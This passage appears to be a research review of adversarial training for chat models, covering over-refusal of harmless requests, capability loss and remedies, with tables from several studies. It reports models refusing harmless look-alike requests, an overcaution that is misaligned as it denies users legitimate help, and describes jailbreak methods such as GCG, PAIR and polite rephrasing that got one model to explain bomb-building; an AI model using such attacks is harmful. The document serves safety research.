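Making a model larger without adversarial training is a poor defence. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs, reports that the benefit of a larger model depends on the type of attack.

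Howe and colleagues trained with GCG, and they suggest that latent attacks, which need less compute, could shift the balance toward the defender. Latent training would save the defender compute only against attacks to which its protection transfers, and the results for PAIR and for short inputs show that it does not always transfer.

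## Refusals and lost abilities in adversarially trained language models

Adversarial training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them. Afterwards, the model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the disguised ones, which is called over-refusal. It may lose some knowledge or give worse answers too. The retrained models below are all open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

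### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Attack prompts often combine a harmful aim with a recognizable form, such as role play or a long hypothetical story. If the training data pairs every prompt of this form with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse any prompt that has the form, whatever its aim.

A toy model with two features shows how adversarial training can push a model towards refusing harmless requests. The first feature is 1 if a request looks like an attack, the second is 1 if it asks for something harmful, and the refusal score is a weighted sum of the two. If both weights start at zero and the model is trained to give harmful attack prompts a score of 1, both weights rise equally to 0.5, because those prompts have both features. A harmless role-play request that looks like an attack then scores 0.5, halfway to a refusal. Adding plain harmless requests to the training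 data doesn't change the weights, because those requests have neither feature and always score 0. Adding one harmless request that looks like an attack, with a target score of 0, changes the weights to 0 and 1, so the role-play request also scores 0.

In a real model, the spread depends on how similar the gradients for two requests are. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ on request $x$ and refusal $r$ changes the log-probability of the same refusal to another request $x'$ by about

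$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related similarity for the first token of the reply. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then replied safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but all three refused over 20% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The gradients for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes remained very similar throughout training, so learning to refuse harmful requests also made the models more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

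Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on the internal values of three other models to separate harmful requests from everyday ones. The classifiers did this well, but they also labelled harmless requests that resembled harmful ones as harmful. Everyday requests rarely contain alarming words, so the classifiers could have learned only to detect those words. The result therefore does not prove that the models lack information about which requests are actually harmful.

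Training on fresh attacks may make the problem worse because it teaches the model to refuse everything within the perturbation budget around a harmful request, which may include some harmless requests. Image classifiers trained with large budgets made a similar mistake when they kept giving the original label after a digit had visibly changed.

### Testing for over-refusal

A test for unnecessary refusals needs harmless requests that look like attacks, to show whether the model refuses requests because of how they look, and plain harmless requests, to show how much ordinary users will notice the refusals. Several public test sets contain the first kind, including XSTest, with 250 handwritten requests, and PHTest, with 3,269 generated ones.

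Refusal rates vary so much between test sets that a model's rate after adversarial training means little without the original model's rate on the same set. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, refused 11% of requests in PHTest, 44% in FalseReject and 65% in a hard version of OR-Bench.

Phrasing also affects refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones in *HarmBench*, mostly short commands such as "Tell me a story" or to explain how to bake a chocolate cake, and checked the replies by hand. They also asked the models 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and counted refusals.

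| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 97.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65% | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 20 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 100% | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 99% | 217 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 |

The model trained with R2D2, which uses token-level attacks, refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it answers is wide, from about 28% to 58%, but the difference from the original Zephyr model is far too large to be chance. The 99% for CAT on Zephyr must be an error or a rounded figure, since any percentage of 40 requests is a multiple of 2.5.

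The R2D2 model had learned to refuse some requests because of their wording. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The same change got it to explain how to build a bomb. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased harmful requests politely, the model complied with 12.5% of them, although it had withstood every GCG attack in the same study. Refusing on this basis can therefore make a model both less useful and easier to attack. R2D2's training included ordinary conversations, but as in the toy model, harmless examples help little if they lack the form that triggers refusals.

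Standard ability tests had hidden these refusals. Chat models normally receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the reply. Safety tests use the template, but the usual versions of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, do not. Without it, R2D2's model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%, and seemed to have lost no ability. ARC also gives the model no opportunity to refuse, because it only compares the probabilities of the possible answers.

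Turning on the template would not have been enough, though, because the R2D2 model still refused only 5.4% of MMLU questions with it, compared with 57.5% of the harmless commands. By contrast, the CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all the commands but refused 217 MMLU questions, so both kinds of test are necessary.

To check for new refusals, a team can give the same harmless prompts to the original model, the retrained model and a control that had the same amount of further training on ordinary data, always using the chat template. The prompts include commands, questions and polite requests. The team can count new refusals as negative flips, meaning prompts that the original model answered and the retrained model refuses. With 1,000 plain requests and a refusal rate of about 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such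 as "I'm sorry". This can miss evasive replies and wrongly count useful answers that begin with an apology, so someone should read a sample of the replies.

### Fine-tuning on the hardest attack prompts

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper, measured over-refusal with such a control. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in four steps:

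1. Take 5,000 harmful attack prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and generate 64 replies to each.
2. Let three safety classifiers vote on every reply. The share of harmful replies is the prompt's difficulty.
3. Keep the prompts that produced both harmful and harmless replies. For the 8B model, this left 2,388 prompts. Another 2,607 had never worked as attacks and five had always worked.
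4. Pair each prompt with one of the model's own harmless replies. Fine-tune on the hardest half of the pairs.

One comparison run used a random half of the pairs instead. The control run used the same number of plain harmless requests with the model's own replies. The mixed runs alternated attack prompts with harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Each of these harmless prompts came with a reply in which the model had answered it.

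The table shows attack success on held-out WildJailbreak prompts and refusals of harmless requests. The attack-like harmless requests come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and the plain ones come from WildGuardMix.

| Model | Training data | Attack success | Refused, attack-like (WildJailbreak) | Refused, attack-like (WildGuardMix) | Refused, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (original) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
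| 8B | Plain requests (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B | Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B | Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B | Random attacks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None (original) | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Plain requests (control) | 11.8% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
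| 3B | Hardest attacks | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B | Random attacks | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B | Hardest attacks, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B | Random attacks, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training the 8B model on the hardest attacks stopped most of the attacks that still worked, but the model then refused about four in five harmless requests that looked like attacks and almost a third of ordinary ones. The control, which used the same amount of computation, barely changed refusals of ordinary requests, so the attack prompts and their replies caused that increase. The control raised refusals of harmless requests that looked like attacks by 8 to 10 points, so the attack data accounts for about 51 points of the 60-point increase.

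Further training on harmless requests also affected safety. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the 8B control complied with 6.8%, compared with 1.1% for the original. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time against the 3B control, compared with 20.1% against the original. Anyone who compared a retrained model only with its original would wrongly attribute such changes to the attack data.

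Mixing harmless attack-like prompts into the training reduced every kind of refusal, but not to the original model's levels. Gupta and colleagues write that attack success stayed well below the original's on all three of their safety tests, which is true of the 3B model but not of the 8B model on the WildGuardMix attacks. The original 8B model's attack success rate on that test was 3.2%. With mixing, the rate was 2.9% after training on the hardest attacks and 4.4% after training on random ones. Training on the hardest attacks without mixing had lowered it to 0.3%.

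In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest attacks instead of random ones lowered attack success by about three points but raised refusals of attack-like requests by 11 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches the model finer distinctions. They report only one random seed, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but their direction is the same for both models.

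They also call the mixed runs strictly better compromises than the unmixed ones. But the mixed runs let more attacks through, so the choice depends on what the model receives. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 9,800 are plain, 100 are harmless but look like attacks, and 100 are attacks. At the measured rates for the 8B model (using the WildJailbreak figures), the outcome would be:

| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks |
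|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 463 | 11.5 |
| Hardest attacks | 3,220 | 2.1 |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 1,450 | 5.1 |
| Random attacks, mixed | 1,667 | 7.9 |

Plain requests account for almost all the refusals, even though their refusal rate is the lowest. The mixed run with the hardest attacks prevents about six attacks and refuses almost a thousand more harmless requests. Real users would probably see fewer refusals, because the plain test requests may be more sensitive than everyday ones. Even so, a team should weigh the plain refusal rate at least as heavily as the higher rate for attack-like requests.

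Gupta and colleagues collected the attacks once and never computed new ones against the changing weights, so this was not adversarial training in the strict sense. All their safety tests also use stored prompts. As with image classifiers retrained on stored attacks, the 2.1% figure does not show how well the fine-tuned model resists someone who attacks it directly. The over-refusal figures do not depend on whether the attacks were stored or new.

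### Knowledge, mathematics and coding

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested what their models could still do. The table shows the change from each original model, in percentage points for MMLU and the easier part of ARC, and in points out of ten for MT-Bench, which grades replies to open questions. They repeated CAPO's fine-tuning without attacks for two models.

| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
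|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | −2.1 | −2.9 | −0.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | −2.2 | +0.5 | −0.61 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO without attacks | −4.1 | −2.1 | not given |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | −0.6 | −10.9 | −1.12 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | −1.4 | −2.6 | −1.18 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO without attacks | −0.1 | +9.4 | not given |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | −3.6 | −1.6 | −0.93 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | −3.6 | −6.0 | −1.77 |
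| Llama 2 7B | CAT | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.23 |

Most models lost little knowledge, but the quality of their open-ended replies fell more noticeably. Zephyr's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.28 to 5.51, about a quarter. MT-Bench uses the chat template, so some of the losses on it may come from refusals or overcautious replies. MMLU and ARC were run without the template here, so their scores cannot reflect such replies.

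The runs without attacks show that the cause of a loss is hard to identify. Phi-3-Mini's MMLU score fell more without attacks than with them, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the loss. Gemma's ARC-Easy score rose by 9.4 points after the same fine-tuning without attacks, but fell by 2.6 points with them. The attacks therefore seem to have lowered Gemma's score by about 12 points, far more than the 2.6-point drop from the original model.

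Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, have more ability in mathematics and coding that training could damage. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, fine-tuned such models on 1,000 examples of written reasoning that contains a mistake and then corrects it. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, then turns to the danger and ends in a refusal. In the other 200, it starts towards refusing a harmless request, then corrects the mistake and ends in a helpful answer. Another language model added these mistakes and corrections to existing examples before training, so this method also trains on a fixed set, although its full name includes the word "adversarial". The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

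| Model | Math-500, before | After | AIME 2024, before | After | LiveCodeBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 92.8% | 93.4% | 51.3% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.0% | 96.2% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 53.0% | 52.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models kept their abilities. Five of the six scores fell, but by two points at most, and the differences on Math-500 are only three or four problems out of 500. These figures rule out a large loss on these tests, but not a small one. The result may not hold for attacks on embeddings or hidden layers, which interfere with the model more directly than a fixed set of written examples does.

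### Remedies for over-refusal

Each row of the next table compares a model with and without a remedy. The tests differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The figures for Lu and colleagues are simple averages over four test sets that they did not use in training. Their figures in the attack column show the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests.

| Remedy | Model | Harmless requests refused, without | With | Attack success, without | With |
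|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless attack-like prompts, one to one (Gupta and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 80–84% | 49–51% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| CAPO instead of CAT (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Phi-3-Mini | 35% | 10% | 40% (PAIR) | 0% (PAIR) |
| Separating look-alikes before safety training (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 18% | 8.5% | 7% | 9% |
| Less weight on harmful look-alikes, and later refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 45% | 25% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
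| Reasoning that corrects itself (Zhu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 42% | 18% | 17% | 9% |

#### Harmless training data

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data is the simplest remedy, but a few may not be enough. Lu and colleagues also tried adding 250 of them to their 21,000 training examples. On the four new test sets, the average refusal rate stayed the same for two of their models and fell from 28% to 22.5% for the third. Gupta and colleagues made look-alikes half of the data and had much larger gains. The higher proportion is a likely reason, although their tests also resembled their training data more closely.

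AdvChain's results may be partly due to the same remedy. A fifth of its examples are harmless requests that the model should answer, and increasing that share lowered refusals further. The table compares it with STAR-1, an earlier set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning about harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues did not test the same harmless requests with direct reasoning, so it is unclear how much the detours add. In support of the detours, they report that safety-trained models often start responding helpfully to a harmless request and then reason their way to a refusal. But they had selected responses that started helpfully and ended in refusal, so a decline in helpfulness was inevitable.

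#### Staying close to the original's outputs

On Phi-3-Mini, the model trained with CAPO, which penalizes large departures from the original model's probabilities, answered far more harmless requests than the one trained with CAT and also resisted most attacks better. The penalty may not be the only reason, because the published settings give CAT an attack budget of 0.3 on this model and CAPO only 0.05, and a smaller budget would itself cause fewer refusals of harmless requests. On Gemma, the models from both methods answered all 40 harmless requests, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the budget.

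Such a penalty also preserves the original model's faults. If the original model refuses a fifth of harmless requests that resemble attacks, as Llama 3 8B did, staying close to it will not reduce that rate.

#### Changing internal representations

Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training. Using 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, they train the model's early layers to make the internal values for the two groups less alike. This makes the two groups' gradients less similar, so learning to refuse harmful requests later has less effect on the harmless ones. All three of their models refused fewer harmless requests. Safety changed little in the two larger models and improved in the smallest.

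The effect on ability varied between models. On the harder part of ARC, Llama 3 8B fell from 56% to 51%, while Qwen2.5 7B rose from 51% to 59%. Llama 3 8B also fell from 45% to 39% on another set of science questions. A language model acting as judge preferred the two larger models' replies to those from ordinary safety training about 46% of the time.

Steering methods shift a model's activations away from the direction associated with refusals while it runs, without changing its weights. Lu and colleagues tested two of these methods. One, Surgical, matched their own method's average refusal rate of 12% on Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge preferred its replies only 36% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, Surgical slightly increased refusals.

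Zhang and colleagues started from a defence called circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activations on harmful content away from their original values. They gave less weight to harmful examples that resemble harmless ones, and they placed part of a harmful reply before each refusal in the training data to give the model more context before it refused. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate on OR-Bench fell below the original model's 40%. Some of this gain may come from training on examples from OR-Bench, but refusals fell by a similar proportion on FalseReject, which they had not used in training. On PHTest there was no gain over the original model.

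Results differed on the other two models. On Mistral 7B, the method cut attack success from 46% to 12% and raised refusals from 14% to 21%, a better compromise than circuit breaking, which raised refusals to 37%. On Qwen2.5 7B, it changed little, with attack success falling from 18.1% to 17.1% and refusals from 15.1% to 14.8%. Other defences made that model much safer but also made it refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

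#### Rewarding reasoning and answers separately

Kim and Kumar (2026) use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better replies to make them more likely, in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They first examined how four open reasoning models handled 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely considered how to comply in their written reasoning, and when they did, their final answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that such reasoning merely confirms a decision to refuse and cannot clear up an ambiguous request.

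Their method therefore rewards the two parts of a reply for opposite things. If $M$ is the highest harmfulness score that an automatic moderation tool gives a text, the rewards for reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-M(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the reasoning more harmful than necessary. On harmless prompts, the model is rewarded for helpfulness. It therefore learns to explore what a harmful reading of a request would involve and still give a safe answer.

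When Kim and Kumar added the rewards together and applied the sum to the whole reply, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the reply made training stable. They report that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, balanced safety and refusals better than other open models of its class and size, and performed comparably to a 7-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method.

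SEAR is closer to adversarial training than the fixed-set methods are, because the current model writes new harmful reasoning at every step and has to recover from it. But its training deliberately puts harmful material into the reasoning, and only the answer has to be safe. A system that shows its reasoning to users or passes it to other software could not use SEAR without filtering the reasoning first.
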